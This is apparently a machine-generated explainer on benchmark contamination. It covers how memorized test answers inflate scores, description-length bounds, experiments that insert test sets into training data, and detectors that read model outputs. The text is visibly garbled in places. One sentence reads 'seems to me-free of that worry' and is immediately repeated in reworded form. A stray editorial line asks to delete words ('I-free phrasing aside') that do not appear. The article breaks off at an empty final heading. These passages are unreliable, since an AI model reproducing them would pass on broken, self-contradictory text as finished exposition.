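# Using the complexity of learned solutions to tell memorized benchmark answers from real skill

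## Why a benchmark score cannot tell a remembered answer from a worked-out one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. A question together with its correct answer is a benchmark item, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. If a model solves 80% of a set of programming problems, people expect it to solve roughly 80% of similar problems that nobody has written yet. That expectation is fair if the model worked the answers out but not if it memorized them in training, and the score looks the same in both cases.

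Researchers have tried to tell remembered answers from worked-out ones by measuring complexity. A store of answers has to grow with each answer added, while a method that works on all cases can stay short, so measuring how much information a model uses might show which one it relies on.

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds the model some text, checks the probability the model gave to the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Training lowers the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1/2, and zero if it gave a probability of 1. Developers train the model first on a very large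 body of mostly web text (pretraining) and then on smaller sets of questions, answers and demonstrations (post-training).

A model's training loss falls both when it learns a general pattern and when it memorizes particular text. Low training loss is therefore no evidence of skill, meaning the ability to answer new questions of the same kind (also called generalization). To measure skill, researchers hold back some examples as test data, which works only if the model never trains on them.

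### How test items reach the training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. It can happen without bad faith, because many benchmarks draw on public material that developers also collect for training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives this as a reason for dropping a well-known test of software repair, whose problems come from open-source code repositories. For certain tasks, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or details of the problem statement word for word.

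Deleting exact copies of benchmark items from training data leaves other material that can point a model toward the answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, samples distilled from other models, and synthetic data. A training text that asks the same thing as a benchmark item in different words is a semantic duplicate. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a training text with a function that does the same job but uses different names and a different procedure, so a search for matching strings would miss it.

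Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish what they trained it on. They covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. One post-training set contained verbatim at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles (the Olmo team has since fixed this). The researchers also found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item and of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. These last two figures depend on another language model's judgment of which pairs match. Each item had hundreds of candidate matches, so even a low false-alarm rate could give many items a spurious duplicate. The researchers therefore had a second model recheck the flagged pairs. They regard their figures as underestimates because they searched only the closest matches.

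The finding about filters seems to me-free of that worry, since it concerns pairs already confirmed as duplicates.

That worry largely doesn't apply to the finding about filters, since it concerns pairs that had already passed the check. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination procedures on those pairs, no single procedure removed more than 6.5% of them. All the procedures together removed about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

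### Exposure, memorization and inflation

A benchmark item's presence in the training data does not show that the score is inflated. The model must also have memorized the item, and that must have raised the score. Memorization here means information in the model about a particular training example beyond what the general pattern in the data supplies. Inflation is the part of a benchmark score that comes from contamination and would disappear on new questions of the same kind.

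Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation methods, point out that finding an item in the training data cannot by itself prove that it affected the model's answer. Showing that the model memorized the item doesn't prove this either. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained small language models on Wikipedia mixed with half of a labeled test set, and held out the other half. They measured memorization as the accuracy gap between seen and unseen sentences when the pretrained model had to fill in the label, and the effect on the score as the same gap after the model had trained on the task itself. In one run the memorization gap was 15 points and the score gap was under 1 point. When the test sentences came early in pretraining, the score gap reached 17 points and exceeded the memorization gap, so their memorization test missed some of what the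 model had retained. These models are tiny by present standards and the numbers won't carry over, but either gap can clearly be larger than the other. Later experiments, such as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, measure the effect on tasks where models write out their answers.

Different mixes of skill and memorization can produce the same benchmark score. Suppose a model can work out a share *s* of the items and has memorized the answers to a share *c*, and that the two are independent. Its expected score is *s* + *c*(1 − *s*), where the second term is the inflation from memorization. A score of 80% fits equally well with a model that has *s* = 0.8 and memorized nothing, one that has *s* = 0.6 and memorized half the answers, or one that has *s* = 0.2 and memorized three quarters. The inflation in these cases is zero, 20 points and 60 points. The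 score gives only one equation for two unknowns, so a second measurement is needed to determine *s* and *c*.

### A table and a rule for addition modulo 113

The standard toy case is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 110 + 5 = 115, which gives 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and storing each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule can be written in 20 characters of Python, or 160 bits, not counting the size of Python itself.

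Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,831, and tested it on the rest. The rule and a table of the training answers would both get every training pair right and would differ only on the other pairs. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes such a table as a control. For the 8,939 pairs missing from it, the only option is a random guess, which is right 1 time in 113, or 0.885%.

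Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of numbers, and it first memorized the answers, then learned to work them out. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs while doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. By then the network was turning each number into a position on a circle and adding by rotation.

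Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines the difference between a remembered answer and a worked-out one using description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a given code. A hypothesis compresses the data if the bits for the hypothesis, plus the bits for whatever it leaves unexplained, come to less than the bits for listing the data. The rule passes this test, with 160 bits against roughly 26,000 for the training answers. The table fails because it is itself a list of the data and grows with it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, make a parallel argument about networks, measuring the size of the weights instead of bits. The memorizing mechanism must change with nearly every added example, while the general one need not, so the general one needs smaller weights once the training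 set is large enough.

A table of answers to a small enough benchmark has a shorter description than a general method for working them out. The answer key to 500 four-option questions is only 1,000 bits long, plus whatever it takes to recognize each question. A general method for answering hard science questions surely takes more, so a preference for short descriptions would favor the answer key.

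### What a short description guarantees

A classical result from 1987 makes the link between shortness and skill exact. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the proof, which takes only a few lines. Consider a rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of fresh examples. The chance that it gets *n* independent examples all right is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most 2ᴸ rules that one can write in *L* bits, so the chance that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is at most 2ᴸe^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule of *L* bits that fits all *n* examples has

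$$\text{error} \le \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If a rule of 1,000 bits fits 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 693 + 3 = 696, and the error is at most about 7%.

The answers alone in the table of 3,831 training pairs take about 26,100 bits, which makes the numerator about 18,100 and the bound 4.7. That bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. More data would not help, because each new pair adds another 6.82 bits to the table. For the bound to fall below 1, the description has to use fewer than about 1.44 bits per example.

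The code has to be chosen before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, someone could invent a code in which a single symbol stands for the table of training answers.

### Where the guarantee stops

The bound applies to fresh examples, drawn independently from the same source as the training examples. A contaminated benchmark item is not fresh, because training adjusted the weights to fit it. The model's success on that item is therefore a training result, and the table gets a perfect training result too. Copies also break the independence assumption, so a hundred copies of one problem count as one example. Semantic duplicates are a middle case because they reword a problem from the training data.

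A long description does not prove that skill is absent either. The error can be zero even when the bound is 4.7. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports on networks that memorized wrong answers mixed into their modular arithmetic training data, but also learned the rule and got 100% of the unseen problems right.

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on half of the addition problems modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers made wrong. At 80%, a network that reproduces all the wrong answers has to store about 35,000 bits that it can't derive from any rule. The networks' raw answers to new problems were poor. But when they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, which is where the circular method of addition would show up, the networks were almost perfect on new problems.

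A filter can itself add the rule it seems to reveal. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* gives an example in its table, where averaging a network's outputs over all pairs with the same sum raised accuracy to 100%, because grouping pairs by their sum already uses the rule. Liu and Lu's filter instead acts on the weights of single neurons. They also ran a check that involves no frequencies, in which they swapped the network's activation function (the fixed nonlinear step inside each neuron) for another after training. The swap preserved or improved accuracy on new pairs and weakened recall of the wrong answers, which makes it more likely that the network learned the rule than that the filter added it.

 

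(The words "I-free phrasing aside" in the last sentence are a slip and should be deleted.)

Some memorization is also necessary. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) give the example of the capital of France, which cannot be worked out from a rule. They analyze learners that must learn a rule from part of the data and memorize random labels for the rest, and find that one model with enough spare capacity can do both. A language model that knows many facts will therefore have a long description, no matter how well it reasons.

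### Whole model, task or item

The question "how complex is the model?" is therefore too coarse. One can measure complexity at three levels, and Liu and Lu's network illustrates each.

The whole network has a long description because it contains thousands of wrong answers. In a language model, most of that length comes from material unrelated to any given benchmark. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, and putting that number into the bound with 10,000 examples gives an "error" of nearly 8 million. Estimates of the bits a model stores per parameter also describe the whole network, as does the basic form of the learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

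The part of the network that performs addition is much simpler than the whole network. A short description of that part, together with a good fit to many independent examples, would be real evidence of skill at the task. But isolating that part is difficult, and Liu and Lu could do it because they knew the mathematical form of the solution. When they tried to sort whole neurons into memorizing and generalizing groups without using that knowledge, the results were worse. Nobody has a comparable formula for answering questions about law or repairing software.

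Whether a model has memorized an item depends on how many bits it uses for that item beyond what its general method supplies. Once the model has learned the rule, a training pair with the correct answer needs no extra bits, while a pair with a wrong answer needs about 6.8.

A benchmark audit mostly needs a measure that works on individual items, because inflation comes from particular items that the model would otherwise have got wrong. A task-level measure can support the claim that the model has some skill, but it does not show how many of the benchmark's answers came from that skill. Even a perfect item-level measure would give only *c*, the share of answers memorized. A model may have memorized the answer to a problem it could also solve, so the auditor still has to test it on questions it has not seen to find *s*.

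## Models trained on test questions on purpose

Researchers can measure how contamination affects a score most directly by training one model on data that includes test questions and a matching model on data that doesn't, then comparing the two. Because they know which questions each model saw and how often, they can also use these models to test methods for detecting memorization.

### Copies of the MATH benchmark in pretraining

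MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics whose test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (January 2026) describes small language models pretrained on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of that test set. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and were trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 model, is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. The copies replaced web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

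Training on up to 10 copies of the test problems made almost no difference to the score. At around 100 copies the score rose sharply, and at the highest numbers of copies the models got nearly everything right. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest's. At 3,162 copies, test problems were almost two thirds of the largest model's data. An accidental leak on that scale is hard to imagine, so the results with few copies are more realistic.

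The gains came from memorization alone. The researchers made two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, the other with the same wording and new numbers. On both versions, the largest model got at most 0.04% right, or 2 problems in 5,000, at every dose. In the earlier formula, *s* is close to zero and the whole score is *c*. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it may not hold for more capable models, which might use a remembered solution to answer a reworded question. These models lacked the mathematical skill to do that.

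### One copy and the loss floor

A single copy hardly moved the score, but it moved the loss a good deal. For each number of copies *R*, the researchers fitted the loss on the test solutions as a function of the computing used in pretraining, *C*:

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}.$$

As *C* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and leaves *E*, the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing. The fitted *E* was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the first corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for each correct token and the second to about 97%. With one copy in the data, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, which is lower than the formula predicts for unlimited computing on clean web text.

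That conclusion depends heavily on the formula. The researchers fitted three constants to five small model sizes and extrapolated to infinity. A model a thousand times larger might well get below the supposed floor on clean data. But a narrower result needs no extrapolation. Almost every model trained on one copy, even a small model, predicted the test solutions better than the largest clean model did.

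The loss therefore changes at much lower doses than the score does. A detector based on loss could correctly flag an item as seen even if training on it did not improve the score.

### More training, higher temperature, longer solutions

The researchers next trained some models for up to 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, using only new web text for the extra training. The extra text lowered the loss on the test solutions in models that had seen few copies, but raised it in models that had seen many, because it diluted the copies. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the smallest model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

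Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small targeted dataset, had similarly mixed effects. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems, test loss fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and rose for models that had seen more. They guess that fine-tuning taught all the models something but also made the contaminated ones forget what they had memorized. They suggest that a drop in test accuracy after such fine-tuning could mean a model is forgetting memorized answers, though this experiment tracked loss, not accuracy.

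A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each token a model picks. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its unadjusted probabilities. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 in models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test questions, and by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on 1,000 copies. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. At 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

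A wrong token early in a recited solution can derail the rest, so the chance of getting through depends on the loss at every step. The researchers found that the loss at the *t*-th token of a solution is roughly *B* + *At*^(−γ). It falls as the model gets further in, because the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reciting all *T* tokens:

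$$P(T) \approx \exp\!\left(-B(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\gamma}\left(T^{1-\gamma}-1\right)\right).$$

If *B* is above zero, the chance of reciting the whole solution correctly falls exponentially with length. With *B* = 0.01 and no other source of error, it is 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. If *B* is close to zero, the chance depends mainly on γ. At γ = 0.5 and *A* = 0.1, it is 17% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. At γ = 2 it stays above 90% for solutions of any length, because the risk of error at each token shrinks fast enough to keep the total risk small. The effective γ is roughly γ divided by the temperature. A model with γ = 0.8 therefore has an effective value of 1.6 at temperature 0.5 and can recite a solution of any length, but at temperature 1 it will eventually make a mistake.

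The researchers call high temperature a "truth serum" that separates memorization from real ability. Their experiment shows that high temperature ruins recitation, but it can't show that real ability survives, because none of their models could solve the problems without memorized answers.

### Why heavily trained models can forget

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions and were much less worried by the results. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and held out 10,000 questions. They scattered the rest through the pretraining data, where some questions appeared 4 times, others 12 times, and others as many as 144 times. The models had 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

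With Chinchilla-optimal training, a few copies of a test question were enough to inflate the score. The 1.6-billion-parameter model got 52% of the held-out questions right, 68% of those it had seen 4 times and 82% of those it had seen 12 times. But the effect shrank with longer training on new text. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training, but an advantage indistinguishable from zero at 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

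To see why, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into one early stretch of training. The advantage peaked at the end of that stretch and then decayed. After a further five Chinchilla-optimal amounts of new text, it was gone even for questions the model had seen 144 times. The text had to be new, because part of the advantage remained when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead. They also inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, and 87% of the gain disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining pretraining.

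Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate (the size of each update) is 0.0003 and the decay setting is 0.1, an update's direct contribution is multiplied by 0.99997 at each step, and about 5% of it is left after 100,000 steps. By this calculation, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and the much larger Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The small models that Bordt and colleagues could check forgot faster than the calculation predicts. Weight decay doesn't explain all of the forgetting, because the MATH models were trained without it and extra text still diluted the effect of the copied test questions.

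The same work mentions a finding that seems to conflict with the optimistic reading. Llama 3 trained for far longer than the Chinchilla-optimal amount, yet its developers estimated that overlap with the training data might have raised its scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two benchmarks of everyday reasoning. But that estimate did not come from an experiment, and questions that overlap with web text may also be easier for other reasons.

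### Does capacity and incentive explain both results?

*The Contamination Paradox* (2025), which shares authors with the MATH study, offers a way to reconcile the findings. How far a model memorizes a test set depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its "incentive" (how much memorizing would lower its overall training loss). Items that make up a larger share of the data have more influence on how training adjusts the weights, so the effect of contamination grows with the test set's share of the training tokens.

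Much of the evidence fits the idea that the gain from training on test questions depends on both their share of the training data and the model's capacity. When the training data grew from 2 to 15 times the Chinchilla amount, twelve copies of each question made up a share seven and a half times smaller, and the advantage disappeared. Bordt and colleagues' Chinchilla-optimal models show the role of capacity. The largest had about 13 times the parameters and training data of the smallest, so four copies made up a share about 13 times smaller, but the gain from them still rose from 6 points to almost 16.

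Larger experiments had similar results. For *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted test questions and other texts up to 256 times. Models memorized less from the same number of copies when the dataset was larger, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized from fewer copies than the smaller ones. For *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) contaminated models of similar sizes with translation test sets, and again found larger effects in the larger models.

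Memorization also depends on when in training a model sees the inserted texts, not only on model size and dose. Wei and colleagues trained several 1-billion-parameter models with the same texts inserted at different points in training, keeping the total dose the same. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than if they had been spread throughout training.

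The effect also depends on the kind of test. Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model gained 11 points from four copies, which made up at most about 0.03% of its data. The MATH model, which was nearly the same size, gained almost nothing from 10 copies, which made up about 0.2%. A multiple-choice score can rise if the right option becomes slightly more probable than the others, but MATH requires the model to write out a solution, and a faint memory isn't enough to complete one. The reconciliation therefore explains why effects shrink with longer training and grow with model size, but predicting the gain in points from a given amount of contamination also requires knowing when the model saw the items and what the test asks for.

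For a modern model, timing is probably the more worrying of the two. During long pretraining, a model may forget copies of test questions scattered through the early web data. Post-training comes last, so little or no later training can cause forgetting, and Spiesberger and colleagues found verbatim ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's post-training data.

### Remembering the wrong twin

WinoGrande is a test of everyday reasoning in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two candidates. Many items come in nearly identical pairs in which a small change in wording reverses the answer. For instance, the answer to "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" is "trophy", but changing "big" to "small" makes it "suitcase". Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence of each pair, so they could test precisely what the model had picked up.

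The contaminated models did worse on the twins of inserted sentences than on sentences from pairs absent from their training data. A model that had learned the reasoning WinoGrande tests would do well on both twins, but one that had memorized the answer to the inserted sentence would repeat it for the twin, where it is wrong.

Changing the format caused similar problems. Wei and colleagues inserted some items as a completed sentence and others as a multiple-choice question. When they tested the multiple-choice items in the sentence format, accuracy was lower the more copies they had inserted. The contaminated models also did not improve on unseen items from the inserted benchmarks, apart from small gains on the trivia benchmark PopQA and on some versions of HellaSwag.

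Altered questions are a popular check for contamination, but the gap between a model's scores on the original and altered questions can overstate the inflation when memorized answers also lower the altered score. Suppose a model would score 70% on both versions without memorized answers, and that memorization raises its score on the original questions to 90% but lowers its score on the altered ones to 55%. The gap is 35 points, but only 20 of them are inflation. The other 15 are the drop on the altered questions.

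### LeakScale: the same question with and without exposure

In the experiments so far, the seen and unseen questions were mostly different, and the researchers relied on random assignment to make the two groups equally hard. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), published in September, instead compared the same question when seen and when unseen. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task shows a code and four possible values, and only one value makes the program run correctly. The task gives no clue to which one. A private record links the code to the correct value, so a model can know the answer only if it has seen that record.

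Singh then trained two adapters for each model and language. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. Singh trained one on the records for half the tasks and the other on the records for the other half, with each record appearing 32 times in each of two formats. Each task could therefore be tested with an adapter trained on its answer and with one that wasn't. The effect of exposure is the average difference in accuracy between the two. Singh measured this effect on the original wording, a reworded version, and a version with a restructured database or programming interface.

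| Model and language | Accuracy, not exposed | Accuracy, exposed | Gain (points) | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

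All twelve gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but they were surprisingly small. Guessing gives 25%, so perfect memory would have added 75 points. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, these gains correspond to knowing between 4% and 14% of the answers after 64 exposures to each. Part of the reason may be that Singh ran the adapters at scale settings between 0.28 and 0.44, which presumably weakened their effect. Each adapter was also trained only once, so a repeat could give somewhat different gains. The experiment is good evidence that exposure raises scores, but the table is a poor guide to how many points to subtract from another model's result.

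The gains on reworded tasks are the more useful finding. Nobody can work out these answers, so the part of a reworded-task score above 25% comes from memory. Singh's result therefore shows that memorized gains can survive rewording, although rewording wiped out the gains in the MATH experiment. The link between the code and its value stays the same however the rest of the task is worded, so a model that has stored the link can still use it. Larger models may be able to do this with ordinary questions too. Bordt and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters gained more than 20 points after training on reworded benchmark questions.

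### Getting better at one benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained on reworded questions, but they measured an improvement on questions the model had not seen, which the other experiments mostly didn't find. They had found how common semantic duplicates were in Olmo 3's training data and wanted to know how such duplicates affect a score. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, together with step-by-step answers written by a stronger model. Then they tested it on that half, the other half, and a related benchmark.

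The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after fine-tuning. MuSR contains reasoning problems set in generated stories, and its related benchmark, TrueDetective, contains detective puzzles. ZebraLogic's related benchmark is ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. MBPP's is HumanEval, and both contain Python exercises.

| Benchmark and training data | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
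|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the two halves improved by the same amount, so there is no sign that the model memorized particular answers. On MBPP, exact copies produced a large gain, almost entirely on the copied items, while semantic duplicates produced a smaller gain on both halves. Most changes on related benchmarks are within the margin of error. The exception is HumanEval, which rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that those duplicates were varied enough to teach some programming.

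They then tested a more realistic share of duplicates. From the matches they had found in Olmo 3's data, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR problems, and trained three base models on it. These models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those 125 problems than models fine-tuned on a clean set, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125.

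Some of the gain in the first set of experiments may have come from the worked answers rather than the questions. A stronger model wrote those answers, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that a better teacher produced larger gains. Olmo 3 may have learned a way of approaching MuSR stories that would have helped no matter which problems it had practiced on. What it learned did not help with TrueDetective.

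Whether this is memorization or skill depends on what counts as a question of the same kind. The MuSR gain did not vanish on fresh MuSR questions, so by the earlier definitions it is skill, not inflation. But the model still solved only about 28% of the detective puzzles, so it would be correct to say that it is good at MuSR problems but not that it is good at working out mysteries. People usually care about the more general ability, and for them this 20-point gain is as misleading as one from a leaked answer key.

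The simplest check for inflation, comparing leaked items with unleaked items from the same benchmark, also fails in this in-between case. On MuSR it would show a gap of about zero and miss all 20 points of inflation. Bordt and colleagues didn't have this problem, since their heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on held-out questions, against 41.9% for a clean one. This may be because small models in pretraining learn little from a few thousand questions beyond the answers.

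Complexity measures would have the same blind spot, because a method that works on every MuSR problem can have a short description even if it is useless elsewhere. But the 14-point gap between the two halves of MBPP after training on exact copies comes from information about particular items, which a measure of memorization might detect.

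## Contamination detectors that read a model's outputs

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what each model had trained on. Someone checking a published benchmark score usually has only the finished model. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. Most contamination detectors either do this for single texts or combine many weak guesses to judge whether a whole benchmark is contaminated.

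Researchers usually grade detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher contamination score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Some studies compute the AUC over whole datasets instead of single texts, and whole datasets are much easier to classify.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check searches the training data for the benchmark. An overlap search cuts each item into runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, and counts how many of them also occur in the training text. It requires no assumption about how models memorize, because it measures only exposure.

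The result of an overlap search depends on the length of the runs and on how the auditor treats punctuation and capitals. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that two well-known overlap studies, one of GPT-3's training data and one of the web corpus C4, made these choices differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Overlap searches also miss reworded items, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed with semantic duplicates. But the main obstacle is getting access to the training data. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data.

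### Low loss and surprising tokens

Likelihood tests need only the probability the model gives to each token of a text. They assume that a model gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on, and that some threshold separates seen from unseen text. The simplest test uses the average loss. Min-K% instead averages the log-probabilities of the least probable K% of tokens, on the theory that unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability, while memorized text contains fewer.

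The table shows made-up losses in bits for two models on an invented test sentence, "Mira packs 14 jars of plum jam into each crate", with each word counted as one token. The models differ only in whether they trained on the sentence.

| Token | Mira | packs | 14 | jars | of | plum | jam | into | each | crate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on it | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
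| Trained on it | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 |

The average loss is 4.0 bits per token for the clean model and 2.6 for the contaminated one. Min-20% uses only the two most surprising tokens. In the clean model these are "Mira" and "plum", which give a score of −(10 + 7)/2 = −8.5. In the contaminated model they are "Mira" and "packs", which give a score of −(8 + 4)/2 = −6. A score closer to zero suggests that the model was trained on the text.

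The totals are description lengths in a code built from the model's probabilities. Training on the sentence shortened its description by 14 bits, and this reduction is memorization in the sense defined earlier. But an auditor has only one of the two models and sees 26 bits, or a Min-20% score of −6, with nothing to compare it to. If the sentence had used Tom, 10 and apples instead of Mira, 14 and plums, it might well have scored −6 under a clean model too.

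Some likelihood tests try to estimate the missing row of the table. The zlib test divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, so that repetitive text doesn't look memorized. Reference-model tests use a second model that has not seen the text. In the MATH experiment, the matched clean models were the reference, which is why a single copy of the test set had such a clear effect on the loss. Outside such experiments, a second model of similar ability with known training data is hard to find.

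### The 2025 test of detector assumptions

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and sorted the methods' assumptions into eight kinds. They tested three of them: that a model gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on, that it can reproduce tokens of that text, and that its predictions vary less on it. For each dataset, they usually took 1,000 examples from the training split and 1,000 from the held-out split, so that the two groups were as alike as possible.

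The detectors performed close to chance on pretraining data. For Pythia-6.9B, one of a family of open models trained on a public corpus called the Pile, the average AUC was 49.0% on the hardest part of the corpus and 51.8% on the easiest. Results were similar for other sizes of Pythia. Fu and colleagues suspect that models in pretraining mostly learn what a kind of text looks like instead of memorizing individual examples. Weak detection would also be expected when the training set is very large, because a model can store only a limited amount.

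Likelihood tests gave mixed results on fine-tuning data. On one medical dataset, the average loss over the first 200 tokens reached an AUC of 99.4%, and Min-25% reached 93.4%. On another dataset used to train the same model, the AUCs were 58.9% and 53.3%. So likelihood tests can work very well after concentrated training on a small dataset, but an auditor who doesn't know how the model was trained can't tell whether a negative result is evidence that the model didn't see the data.

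They then mixed the groups, taking seen examples from one subject area and unseen examples from another. The AUC was high when the seen text came from an area that is easy to predict and low when it came from a hard one, so the detector was mostly measuring how easy the text was to predict.

### When seen text is simply older text

That experiment deliberately created a problem that many detector evaluations have by accident. Researchers often use text published after a model's training ended, because the model can't have seen it. WikiMIA, a popular test set for detectors, combines Wikipedia articles about older events with articles about newer ones. The two groups differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in whether the model was trained on them, so a detector can get a high score from topic and vocabulary alone.

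Braun measured the size of these differences by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart without running the audited model. The classifier was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA. On training and held-out text from two parts of the Pile, it was 49% to 52% accurate, which is chance. A detector's high AUC on WikiMIA is therefore weak evidence that it detects memorization.

Differences between the seen and unseen texts can also cause a detector to give seen text lower contamination scores. In *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025) mixed seen and unseen texts in known proportions and checked whether each detector's average score rose with the share of seen text. For the zlib test, the rank correlation was 0.97 on WikiMIA but −1.00 on BookMIA, a similar collection of book passages, where the average score fell as the share of seen text rose.

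Pooling many texts doesn't remove the problem and can make it worse. Suppose seen texts score on average only 0.07 standard deviations higher than unseen ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 52%. The difference is 1.6 standard errors with 1,000 texts in each group and 5 with 10,000. A difference of the same size caused only by style would become just as significant.

### Shuffled items and unfinished questions

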